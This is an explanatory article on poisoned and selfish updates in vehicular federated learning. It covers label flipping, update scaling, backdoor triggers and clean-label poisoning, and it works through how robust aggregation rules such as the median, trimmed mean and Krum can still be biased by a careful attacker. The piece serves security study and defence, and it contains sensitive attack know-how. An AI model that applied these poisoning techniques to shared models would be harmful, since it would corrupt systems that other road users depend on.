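# Poisoned and selfish updates in vehicular federated learning, and whether blockchain checks help

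## What do vehicles share when they train a model together, and who can corrupt it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model, called an update. A central party, the aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared model, the global model, and the cycle repeats. Google proposed the method for mobile devices in 2016, according to Wang and Hu's *Blockchain-based Federated Learning* (2021). Researchers have since adapted it to cars.

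The aggregator never sees the vehicles' data, so it cannot directly check that an update came from honest training. A vehicle can send a corrupt update that damages the model, or an empty one that adds nothing. Many researchers propose to guard against such updates with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly rewrite. It is unclear whether the blockchain itself improves the model, because most of these proposals also include an ordinary filter for bad updates, which any server could run without a blockchain.

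### One training round

Training involves vehicles, a cloud server, and roadside units (RSUs), which are fixed radio and computing stations that sit between the two and communicate with passing cars. Raw data stays in the car because it can include private information. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (Islam and Zulkernine, 2025) lists travel patterns, frequently visited places, contacts, braking habits, and the face and fingerprint scans that unlock some vehicles.

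A round begins when the roadside unit broadcasts the current global model to every vehicle in range. Each vehicle runs the model on a batch of its own examples, measures the errors, and calculates changes to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) that would reduce them. It uploads those changes by radio. The roadside unit averages the changes it receives, applies the average to the global model, and broadcasts the result to whichever vehicles are in range by then. *FedPGT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of this kind, with one roadside unit and no cloud server.

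The standard rule for the averaging step is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $t$ is the round number and $w_t$ is the global model at the start of the round, written as a single list of weights. $S_t$ is the set of vehicles whose updates arrive in that round. For each vehicle $k$ in $S_t$, the update $\Delta_k$ is the vehicle's weights after local training minus $w_t$, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples behind it. $n$ is the total number of examples across $S_t$. A vehicle with twice the data therefore gets twice the influence. Some systems, such as the one by Yan and colleagues, give every vehicle an equal share instead.

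The aggregator has only the vehicle's word for $n_k$. That will matter shortly.

When a cloud server is added, each roadside unit averages the updates from its own vehicles and sends the cloud that average and its total count of examples. The cloud then averages those averages, weighted by the counts, which gives exactly the same result as if every vehicle had reported directly. But the cloud no longer receives individual updates, so the roadside units have to do any checks on single vehicles.

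The update a vehicle shares can be the full set of new weights, the change in them, or only the largest changes. With very large pre-trained models, even the largest changes are too much to send, and Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks*, expect vehicles to freeze most of the model and exchange only small add-on modules that they have trained locally.

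### What the models are for

One common task is misbehaviour detection. Connected cars constantly broadcast short safety messages with their position, speed and heading, and a classifier in the receiving car tries to detect false or abusive ones. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated this with 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data, and trained them to recognise a flood of messages meant to clog the channel. Vehicles that trained alone reached 68% accuracy on average. When they exchanged models with their neighbours, the average rose to 80%, and the worst-performing vehicle's accuracy rose from 47% to 70%. Some vehicles had only three test examples, so the figure for the worst vehicle is unreliable, but the gain in the average fairly illustrates the benefit of federated learning.

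Another task is trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. A third is relay selection. When a message has to travel further than one radio hop, a vehicle must choose a neighbour to forward it, and a trained model can rank the candidates.

These are mostly research systems, and no carmaker appears to have announced that it trains production models this way on customers' cars. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the closest example, a platform that had been in production for over a year and had produced a dozen driving models. But NVIDIA is a supplier, and the participants are two training systems rather than cars on the road. Each system holds data from a different country because privacy law restricts moving the data across borders. The server collects from one participant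 at a time, so the averaging formula above does not describe this platform.

Work on actual fleets is at an earlier stage. AI Sweden's *Federated fleet learning* describes an experiment using a development fleet lent by Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, is funding further projects with Zenseact. *DREAM* (2025) runs to August 2027 and includes a testbed, while *DART2* (2026) leaves industrial deployment for later. Meanwhile, carmakers keep collecting data centrally. Mobility Global reported in July 2026 that Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software arm, trained their driving software partly on data from fleets of up to 1,500 vehicles. Across all industries, Fraunhofer ISI's *Is the future of AI really federated?* (2025) found few large, convincing uses of federated learning. So nearly all the evidence about attacks on vehicular systems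 comes from simulation, and there is no record of real incidents to check it against.

### Why roads make it harder

A car travelling at 25 metres per second crosses 500 metres of radio coverage in 20 seconds. In that time it has to receive the model, train it, and upload its update. *FLAD* (2025), a design for training driving models across vehicles, roadside stations and the cloud, points out that vehicles may leave before the round is over and that the group available for the next round changes unpredictably. Borazjani and colleagues add that a parked electric car on a charger has spare power and computing capacity, while a moving one needs its processor for driving. The cars that take part may therefore be a skewed sample of those on the road.

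Bandwidth also limits what vehicles can share. A full update to a fairly small model, with a million weights at 32 bits each, is 32 million bits, and all the vehicles in range share the same channel. Yan and colleagues have vehicles send the largest changes first, so that an interrupted upload is still useful. Each entry then needs 20 extra bits to identify its weight, but the largest tenth of the entries takes only 5.2 million bits. In their simulations, all the methods did about equally well when top speed was 5 metres per second. At 25 metres per second they all did worse, and methods that discarded incomplete uploads declined more than this one.

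This makes dishonest updates harder to detect. An honest update may arrive with most of its entries set to zero because the car drove away, and an aggregator in contact with a vehicle only once, for 20 seconds, has no history with which to assess it.

Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is a separate draw from the same source. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) explains that vehicle data is non-IID because it varies with driving habits, location and conditions. This widens the gap between each vehicle's model and the global one, and the gap grows over the rounds. A car that has only driven on motorways will push the model in a different direction from a delivery van in a city centre, even though both are honest. Any filter that treats unusual updates as suspicious therefore risks rejecting honest vehicles.

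Experiments differ in how unevenly they divide data among vehicles. Yan and colleagues gave each vehicle just two of the ten categories in a standard image collection, which is harsh, but they split their trajectory data evenly across 40 subsets, which is probably more even than in any real fleet. In the safety-message simulation of Demir and colleagues, vehicles held between 86 and 2,514 training examples, so under the weighted formula the vehicle with the most data would have 29 times the influence of the one with the least. A vehicle can gain that influence without the data by lying about $n_k$.

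### Four actors

Bad updates, and bad global models, come from parties with quite different motives.

| Actor | Knows | Controls | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious vehicle | The global model, the training procedure and its own data; perhaps something about the other updates or the filter | Its data, its update and its claimed $n_k$; perhaps several vehicles at once | A model that is worse in general, or that fails in a situation of its choosing |
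| Selfish vehicle | The global model and its own data | How much it trains, what it sends and whether it cooperates | The model or a reward, at the least cost in battery, computing and bandwidth |
| Honest vehicle with bad sensors or data | The global model and its own data, but not that the data is wrong | The same things as any vehicle, and it follows the instructions | A good model |
| Dishonest aggregator | Every update it receives, every claimed $n_k$ and who took part | Who joins, which updates count and what model goes out | To save work, favour some participants or bend the model |

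A malicious vehicle can be impossible to distinguish from an honest one with a broken sensor. The dataset behind the safety-message experiment labels sensor faults and deliberate attacks separately, but only because its makers generated both. An aggregator on a real road gets no such labels. This hardly matters if the aim is just to protect the model, since either update should be discarded, but it matters a great deal once the system starts to fine or ban vehicles.

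A selfish participant need not intend harm. Wang and Hu observe that ordinary federated learning asks participants to spend computing power and pays them nothing, so doing less work is the rational choice for an owner who gets the global model anyway. A selfish vehicle might train on only part of its data, or act as a free-rider by skipping training and sending back a plausible-looking update. In a relay network, it might also decline to forward other vehicles' messages.

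The dishonest aggregator differs from the other three because a filter it runs itself cannot stop it from discarding good updates or announcing a global model unrelated to the updates it received. Wang and Hu also include server failure here, because if the only server crashes or an intruder takes it over, training stops or goes wrong for every vehicle. One alternative is to have no aggregator. In the scheme of Demir and colleagues, each vehicle merges its neighbours' models into its own. This removes the single point of failure, but each vehicle must then handle bad updates by itself.

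Suppose the model has a single weight and ten vehicles hold equal amounts of data. Nine train honestly and each sends an update of +1. If the tenth sends −9, the average is 0 and the model does not change. If it sends −19, the average is −1 and the model moves backwards. Plain averaging puts no limit on how far one vehicle can push the model. The attacker can also be subtler and lie about how much data it has. If it claims nine times as many examples as each of the others, its update counts for half of the average, so it can bring the average to 0 by sending −1, which is no larger in size than the honest updates.

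In the same example, a selfish vehicle that sends 0 lowers the average to 0.9, so the model still improves, but more slowly. A vehicle with a badly miscalibrated sensor could send −9 in good faith. A dishonest aggregator can receive +1 from all ten vehicles and announce an average of 0.

### Ledgers, consensus and smart contracts

A ledger here is a record that several parties each hold a copy of and extend only by an agreed procedure. The best-known kind is a blockchain, which is built using hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length code that a computer can calculate from any file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A vehicle can therefore publish the hash of an update now and reveal the update later, and anyone can check that it is the same update.

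A blockchain gathers new entries into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so the tampering shows. *Integration of Blockchain Technology and Federated Learning in Vehicular (IoT) Networks* (Javed, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls such ledgers tamper-evident as well as tamper-resistant.

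Since many computers hold copies of the ledger, they need a rule, called a consensus mechanism, for deciding which block comes next. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers race to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the block. This is robust but uses a great deal of computing power. Bitcoin is also public, so anyone can join. A permissioned ledger admits only approved members, which in a vehicular system could be the operators of the roadside units. Parties called validators check entries before they are added. Consensus determines which entries are on the record and in what order, but not whether their content is true.

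A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that runs when its conditions are met. The parties that maintain the ledger have to agree on the result, so no single party can fake it. Wang and Hu list the removal of unreliable updates among the benefits that a blockchain brings to federated learning, but a contract removes them only if someone writes in a filter, a rule that rejects or shrinks such updates. Suppose the ten vehicles above send their numbers straight to a ledger and a smart contract only averages them. An aggregator can no longer receive ten +1s and announce 0, because anyone with a copy of the ledger can redo the sum. But a vehicle can still send −9, and the contract will correctly compute 0 and record it in every copy.

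## How does a poisoned update damage the shared model?

A car sends its updates through its on-board unit, the computer that handles its radio messages. According to *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024), an attacker can take over that unit physically, wirelessly or with malware. An attacker who owns the car doesn't need to break in.

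An attacker can poison either the data or the model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, and the ordinary training software turns them into a harmful update. In model poisoning, the attacker writes or alters the update itself. The crudest method is to send random numbers in place of trained weights, as Badu-Marfo and colleagues did in a simulation that predicted traffic speeds in downtown Toronto. Random weights make a model worse at everything, so the people running the training are likely to notice. More careful attackers damage only one part of the model's behaviour.

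### Label flipping

In label flipping, the attacker relabels every example of a chosen source class as a chosen target class. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) studied this attack on a model that classifies road surfaces from camera images. In one version, the malicious vehicles relabelled pictures of standing water as dry road and then trained exactly as instructed. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or the training software, which *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) gave as a reason to take the attack seriously.

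The damage comes from the way classifiers learn. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual training method, each example pushes the score of class $c$ up or down in proportion to

$$y_c - p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model currently gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all others. Suppose the model gives a picture of standing water a probability of 0.9 for "water" and 0.1 for "dry". The correct label pushes the water score up by 0.1. The flipped label pushes it down by 0.9. A good model is already close to the true answer and far from the false one, so here the false label pushes nine times as hard.

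The push weakens as the model gives way. If a fraction $f$ of all the water pictures carry the false label, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to "water", the two pushes balance when

$$(1-f)(1-p) = f\,p, \qquad\text{that is, when } p = 1-f.$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, the model would be 70% confident in "water" and still answer correctly. In this simple picture, flipping labels lowers the model's confidence, but the model answers wrongly only when the flipped labels outnumber the true ones.

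Experiments have often found more damage than that. Tolpegin and colleagues trained an image classifier with 50 participants, five of whom took part in each round. When 40% of the participants relabelled dogs as cats, the finished model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Random selection is probably part of the reason. If 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, a random five will have a malicious majority about 31% of the time. The model could recover if the attackers stopped early, so attacks in the last rounds did the most lasting harm.

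Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and picked 20 for each round. They tested six types of model on three tasks (classifying road friction, surface material and unevenness). Under plain averaging, the share of attacked-class pictures that the model recognised fell by 43 percentage points on average, and the share it mistook for the target class rose by 36 points. Overall accuracy fell by less than 10 points. The data was non-IID, meaning its distribution differed between vehicles, so in some rounds few honest vehicles may have had many pictures of the attacked class to counteract the mislabelled ones.

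*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites contrary work that found this kind of poisoning largely ineffective in federated learning because averaging dilutes it. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) started from a well-trained sketch classifier and had ten participants retrain only its last layer. Label flipping worked only when the attacker relabelled most of the source class, much as the balance above predicts. They concluded that the damage depends on how much poisoned data reaches the average, and that the number of malicious participants is a poor guide to it. That seems right, and it helps reconcile the results, because 30 malicious cars in 100 may hold a small share of the fleet's water pictures or most of them.

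*AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that a flipped label can also produce an update of ordinary size. A limit on the size of updates would do little against such an update.

### Scaling the update

An attacker who finds dilution a problem can cancel it by multiplying. Suppose $m$ vehicles report in a round and the aggregator gives each an equal share:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k$$

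Vehicle $a$ has trained a harmful model $X$ in private and wants it to become the next global model. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$\Delta_a = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k\neq a}\Delta_k.$$

Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the last term is small and $\Delta_a \approx m\,(X - w_t)$. The attacker therefore multiplies the change it wants by the number of vehicles. For the earlier example with ten vehicles, the exact formula gives $10 \times (-1) - 9 = -19$.

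If the aggregator weights each update by the number of examples its sender claims, the attacker has to multiply its update by $n/n_a$, the total number of examples divided by the number the attacker claims. An attacker that claims half of all the examples only has to double its update.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced this attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and called it model replacement. They noted that the attacker need not know the number of participants, because it can raise the scaling factor a little each round and test each new global model to see whether the attack has worked. In their image experiment, the server moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of ten updates, so the factor was 100 instead of 10.

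A server that can inspect individual updates can easily spot one that is a hundred times the planned size. Some systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot measure any single one. Where the server does check sizes, the attacker can scale the update up to the limit and accept a weaker effect.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To install one, the attacker adds the trigger to some of its training examples, changes their labels to the answer it wants, and mixes them with correctly labelled examples. The model learns to give that answer when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise.

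The trigger can be a pattern of pixels or an ordinary object. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to classify green cars as birds while still classifying other cars correctly. They also described a road version, in which every car with the shared model would classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign, without the attacker having to alter any billboards.

In experiments, a single scaled update from one participant raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in one round without affecting the model's ordinary accuracy. The same poisoned data without scaling failed to install the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, attackers who controlled 1% of the participants and scaled their updates did as well as attackers who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

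Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment gives newer figures for backdoors without scaling. The trigger worked 21.9% of the time when 30% of the participants were malicious, 31.3% when half were, and 54.7% when all were. Accuracy on ordinary sketches never fell by more than 0.8 points, so a developer who tested the model only on clean data would have had almost no warning.

### Poisoning a network of 94 vehicles

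Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping and backdoors on vehicle data in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*. They reused the simulation from the group's earlier study, in which 94 vehicles learn to tell a flood of malicious safety messages from benign ones and share models without an aggregator. The 64,779 messages come from the simulated VeReMi Extension dataset, and each has 22 features, such as position and speed. The attacker wants the classifier to label the malicious messages as benign.

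The researchers first flipped labels in one vehicle that trained alone. With clean data, it missed 23% of malicious messages. Flipping half of its malicious labels to benign raised this to 54%. Flipping all of them inevitably raised it to 100%, because the vehicle then had no examples labeled malicious to learn from.

The attacks targeted 25, 47 or 70 vehicles, chosen by their position in the network. One ranking used the average size of a vehicle's connected group, which is all the vehicles it could reach directly or through others. Another used the share of time a vehicle had any connection. The table gives the share of malicious messages that the network missed, with 201 rounds of training.

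| Vehicles attacked | Chance of flipping each malicious label | Missed, when chosen by group size | Missed, when chosen by time connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 25 | 100% | 56% | 54% |
| 47 | 50% | 58% | 51% |
| 47 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 70 | 50% | 69% | 65% |
| 70 | 100% | 84% | 86% |

A third ranking, by number of neighbours, is unreliable because the probabilities in two of its six rows don't add up to 1, as they should. The paper also gives no matching figure for the network without an attack, so the table shows how the damage grows but not how much of the first 46% the attackers caused.

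The group's earlier study does have that baseline, though in it Demir and colleagues flipped labels in both directions and measured accuracy. When they flipped every label in the 25 vehicles with the largest connected groups, average accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. With 70 such vehicles, it fell to 55%, little better than guessing. The errors travelled over several hops and reached vehicles whose own data was clean. Vehicles in larger groups also tended to have better models, so the connections that help a vehicle learn also expose it to poisoned updates.

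Demir and colleagues used position as the trigger for their backdoor. They took the training messages sent from farthest from the map point (0, 0), overwrote their positions with (0, 0), and changed their labels from malicious to benign. At test time they wrote the same position into malicious messages. A vehicle that trained alone, with 10% of its samples poisoned, classified 94% of these messages as benign. It missed 26% of ordinary malicious messages, compared with 27% before the attack, so this miss rate did not reveal the backdoor.

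The network was harder to backdoor. Attacking 10 vehicles raised the average success rate to just above 20%, and reaching 90% required attacking about 70. Demir and colleagues conclude that sharing models gives substantial resilience against backdoors.

This is true for an attacker who wants to blind one particular car, but the opposite may be true for one who wants to blind the whole fleet. Suppose all 94 vehicles trained alone and behaved like the one that Demir and colleagues tested. Ten poisoned vehicles would accept 94% of the triggered messages, and the other 84 would accept 1.5%, the rate before poisoning. The average would be 11%, about half the rate in the network. With 70 poisoned vehicles, the average would be 70% for vehicles training alone and 90% for the network. Sharing weakens the backdoor in the poisoned cars but spreads some of it to all the others. This estimate is rough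 because it treats one vehicle, the best performer, as typical of the fleet, but it is a reason not to conclude that sharing is safer.

The attackers in this experiment also never scaled their updates. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) tested scaling in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*. In a network of 60 participants learning to read handwritten digits, they poisoned half the data of three well-placed attackers and multiplied those attackers' updates by ten. The backdoor's success rate reached 99%. They also found that well-connected attackers had roughly twice the success rate of randomly chosen ones while the model was still improving, but that position made little difference once training had converged. Demir and colleagues did not make this comparison. Reading digits is an easier task than modelling road traffic, and the connections in these networks stayed fixed,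 unlike those between moving cars. But Syros and colleagues used only three attackers among 60 participants, compared with 70 among 94, and scaling probably explains much of the difference.

### Clean-label poisoning

A flipped label contradicts its example. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* notes that this makes label flipping easier to detect than clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the features but leaves the labels alone.

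Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, built such an attack for the same safety messages. It has three steps:

1. Find the features that matter most to the classifier, using SHAP scores, a common measure of how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions.
2. For each of these features, take an extreme value from the malicious messages, above their 99th percentile.
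3. Write those values into 10% of the benign messages and keep the label "benign".

The classifier now trains on messages that are marked harmless but contain values typical of an attack, so it learns to accept those values. The attacker then writes the same values into its real malicious messages. In the simulation, the attack's success rate rose with the number of compromised vehicles, while accuracy on unaltered messages stayed almost constant. Sagduyu and colleagues show the success rates only in a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the backdoor figures.

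The attacker still has to put a fixed set of values into each message it wants to get through, so in practice the attack differs little from one with an explicit trigger, although it is described as having none. Its novelty is that it changes no labels, which could matter on the road if a trusted party assigns the labels and the attacker can alter only the features.

### Cleaning the data in the car

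Both papers propose removing poisoned data before training starts. Demir and colleagues counter label flipping by compressing the 22 features of each message into two numbers, then finding the centre of the malicious messages and the centre of the benign ones. If a message labelled benign lies closer to the malicious centre, the vehicle treats it as poisoned and deletes or relabels it.

In a test on 1,582 messages, 443 of them poisoned, this method flagged 78% of the poisoned messages. It also wrongly flagged 27% of the benign ones, so an unattacked vehicle could lose about a quarter of its benign examples. This version had an advantage because it used centres calculated from labels known before the attack, which a real vehicle may not have. Across the network, the cleaning improved detection of malicious messages by 23% on average.

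The defence against backdoors removes outliers. The vehicle finds the median of its position values, measures how far each message lies from it relative to the typical distance, and drops messages more than about two standard deviations away. Detection improved by 38.8% on average. But the defenders knew to look at position, and a trigger at (0, 0) stands out only if the car seldom receives messages from near that point. An attacker could choose a trigger in the middle of the car's usual area, where this test would find few outliers.

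The cleaning method of Sagduyu and colleagues is more elaborate. It runs once in each vehicle and gives every benign-labelled message a suspicion score,

$$S = 1.75\,s_{\text{dist}} + 1.25\,s_{\text{tail}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{loss}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{knn}} + 0.75\,s_{\text{dup}}.$$

The first term of the score is higher when the message is closer to the malicious average than to the benign one, and the second counts features with extreme values typical of malicious messages. The third measures how poorly the "benign" label matches the model's prediction. The fourth is the share of malicious labels among the 11 most similar messages, and the last counts near-identical copies. If a message scores more than 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, the vehicle considers it suspicious. The vehicle relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious, up to a set limit, and may delete others.

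This kept the attack's success low at every number of compromised vehicles tested, without reducing accuracy on clean messages. But the defense is closely fitted to this attack. The second term checks for extreme values like those the attacker writes in, and the last checks for the copies that overwriting produces. An attacker could add a little random noise and pick less extreme values, but Sagduyu and colleagues did not test this.

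A bigger problem with all three methods is that they run inside the vehicle, so they depend on whoever controls it. Cleaning can help if an honest owner's car has picked up bad data from a faulty sensor or someone else's false messages. If the owner is the attacker, or malware controls the on-board unit, the cleaning step does not run. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the whole training process on its own device. The other vehicles receive an update either way, and nothing in it proves that the data was cleaned. Cleaning also cannot stop an attacker who trains on clean data and then alters the update.

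### When attacking and defending both cost something

Sagduyu and colleagues also use a game between one attacker and one defender to study when an attack or a defence is worth its cost. Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ the lower rate with it. Let $c_A$ be the cost of attacking and $c_D$ the cost of defending. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

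| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | $-r_D - c_D,\;\; r_D - c_A$ | $-c_D,\;\; 0$ |
| **Do not defend** | $-r_A,\;\; r_A - c_A$ | $0,\;\; 0$ |

Write $\Delta = r_A - r_D$ for the amount by which the defence lowers the success rate. (This $\Delta$ has nothing to do with the updates $\Delta_k$.) A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Which one applies depends on the costs:

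| Equilibrium | Cost of attacking | Cost of defending |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | $c_A \le r_D$ | $c_D \le \Delta$ |
| Attack, no defence | $c_A \le r_A$ | $c_D \ge \Delta$ |
| No attack, no defence | $c_A \ge r_A$ | any positive cost |
| Both sides randomise | $r_D < c_A < r_A$ | $0 < c_D < \Delta$ |

In the last case, attacking is worthwhile only if the defence is off, and defending is worthwhile only if an attack is likely enough, so both sides randomise. The attacker attacks with probability $c_D/\Delta$, which makes the defender indifferent between defending and not defending. The defender defends with probability $(r_A - c_A)/\Delta$, which makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking. For example, with the invented values $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $c_D = 0.15$, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the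 time.

If defence has any cost, defending with no attack is never an equilibrium, because a defender who expects no attack does better by not defending. The condition for no attack, $c_A \ge r_A$, does not involve $r_D$. A better defence can make attacks rarer or less successful, but in this model it cannot rule them out. Sagduyu and colleagues vary hypothetical costs across a range and do not estimate what an attack or a round of cleaning would cost on a real fleet.

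In the game, a single defender can switch on the cleaning in every vehicle. If attackers instead own the compromised vehicles and leave it off, the success rate is the same with or without the defence, so $r_D = r_A$ and $\Delta = 0$. Cleaning is then not worth any positive cost, and the attacker attacks whenever $c_A$ is below $r_A$. Whoever receives updates from those vehicles has to provide the protection against them.

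## How do filters decide which updates to keep?

An aggregator has little evidence for judging an update. It has the other vehicles' updates, perhaps updates from earlier rounds, and perhaps some data of its own. Different filters use different parts of this evidence.

A filter's rule has to depend on the updates themselves. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the updates are averaged with fixed, non-zero weights, an attacker can scale its update to overcome them. In this field, "Byzantine" describes participants that may behave in any way at all.

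Suppose the model has one weight and five vehicles send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −8. The first four are honest, and the aggregator should recover their average, 1.05. The plain average of all five is −0.76, which moves the model the wrong way. Below, $m$ is the number of updates in a round, $f$ the number of malicious ones and $d$ the number of weights in the model.

### Median and trimmed mean

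The coordinate-wise median takes each weight of the model separately, sorts the $m$ values that the vehicles sent for it, and uses the middle one. The trimmed mean also sorts them, but drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest and averages the rest. For weight $j$,

$$g_j = \frac{1}{m-2b}\sum_{k\in U_j}\Delta_{k,j}$$

where $U_j$ is the set of vehicles whose values survive the trimming. In the example the median is 1.0. Trimming one value at each end removes −8 and 1.2, and the mean of the other three is also 1.0. Both rules are cheap, since the aggregator only has to sort $m$ numbers for each of $d$ weights.

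Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved limits on the error of both rules, assuming that every honest participant draws its data independently from the same source. The median needs an honest majority but no estimate of the number of attackers. The trimmed mean needs $b$ to be at least $f$, and its proof requires extreme values to be rarer among honest updates than the median's proof does, but it guarantees a lower error when each participant has little data.

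If $b$, the number of values trimmed from each end, is too small, malicious updates can badly distort the average. For example, when two of the five vehicles send −8 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, trimming one value from each end leaves −8, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of −2.03. Setting $b$ too large discards honest values.

Handling each weight separately works less well in large models, because an attacker can slightly bias every weight at once. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that without strong assumptions about the honest updates, the worst-case error of both rules grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, while the best possible rules avoid this growth. For a model with a million weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is a factor of 1,000.

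### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in the same 2017 paper, treats each update as a point in $d$-dimensional space and selects the one with the closest neighbours. It gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the whole round's result. With five updates and one assumed attacker, each score uses two neighbours:

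| Update | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| −8 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 160.21 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and Krum breaks ties by taking the vehicle with the lowest identifier.

Two attackers working together can defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose they join the four honest vehicles and send −14.2 and −2. The average of all six updates is then −2, and the average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the rule would choose −2. Krum ignores distant updates, so one attacker can't use extreme values to make another look central.

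Krum needs an upper bound $f$ on the number of attackers, and $2f+2$ must be less than the number of vehicles, $m$. Ten vehicles can therefore include at most three attackers. The proof also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from the same distribution and to agree closely. With ten vehicles and two attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than a sixth of that gradient's length. Vehicles with very different data may fall far short of this requirement.

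Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of vehicles because it compares every pair of updates. For 100 vehicles and a model with a million weights, it calculates 4,950 distances, each over a million numbers. A server can handle this, but the computation becomes heavy with large fleets or models.

Multi-Krum averages the $q$ updates with the lowest scores instead of keeping just one. With $q=4$, it drops −8 and returns 1.05, exactly the honest average. Practitioners have long preferred it, but the first proof that it is robust came only in February 2026, from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient, the worst possible value of

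$$\frac{\lVert \text{output}-\text{honest average}\rVert^2}{\text{average squared distance of honest updates from their average}}.$$

A lower coefficient is better. For 100 vehicles, 20 of them malicious, their formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.6 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's between 1.3 and 4.4 when it keeps 80 updates. An earlier analysis, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), had an upper limit of 8 for Krum. The two ranges overlap, so the theory doesn't yet prove that Multi-Krum is better in the worst case, although it points the same way as the experiments. (Both analyses count one more neighbour than the original Krum. In the five-update example, 1.0 and 1.1 tie under either version.)

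Both the trimmed mean and Krum need $f$, the number of Byzantine clients, as an input. On a road, the aggregator normally has only an estimate of $f$, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum in that case.

### Why a small bias survives

Now suppose the attacker sends 0.7 instead of −8.

| Rule | Result with −8 | Result with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
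| Plain average | −0.76 | 0.98 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum, one assumed attacker | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The median and trimmed mean don't change, but both were already slightly wrong because the attacker's value takes a place at the low end of the list, which shifts the middle from 1.05 down to 1.0. If the attacker had sent 1.4, both rules would have returned 1.1. Sending a more extreme value doesn't affect either result, but the attacker can still choose the direction of the error.

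Multi-Krum rejects 0.7, so the attacker has to send a value closer to the honest ones. If it sends 0.85, its two nearest neighbours are 0.9 and 1.0, and its score is 0.025. The honest 1.2 now has the worst score, 0.05, so Multi-Krum rejects it and keeps the attacker's update. The result falls to 0.96.

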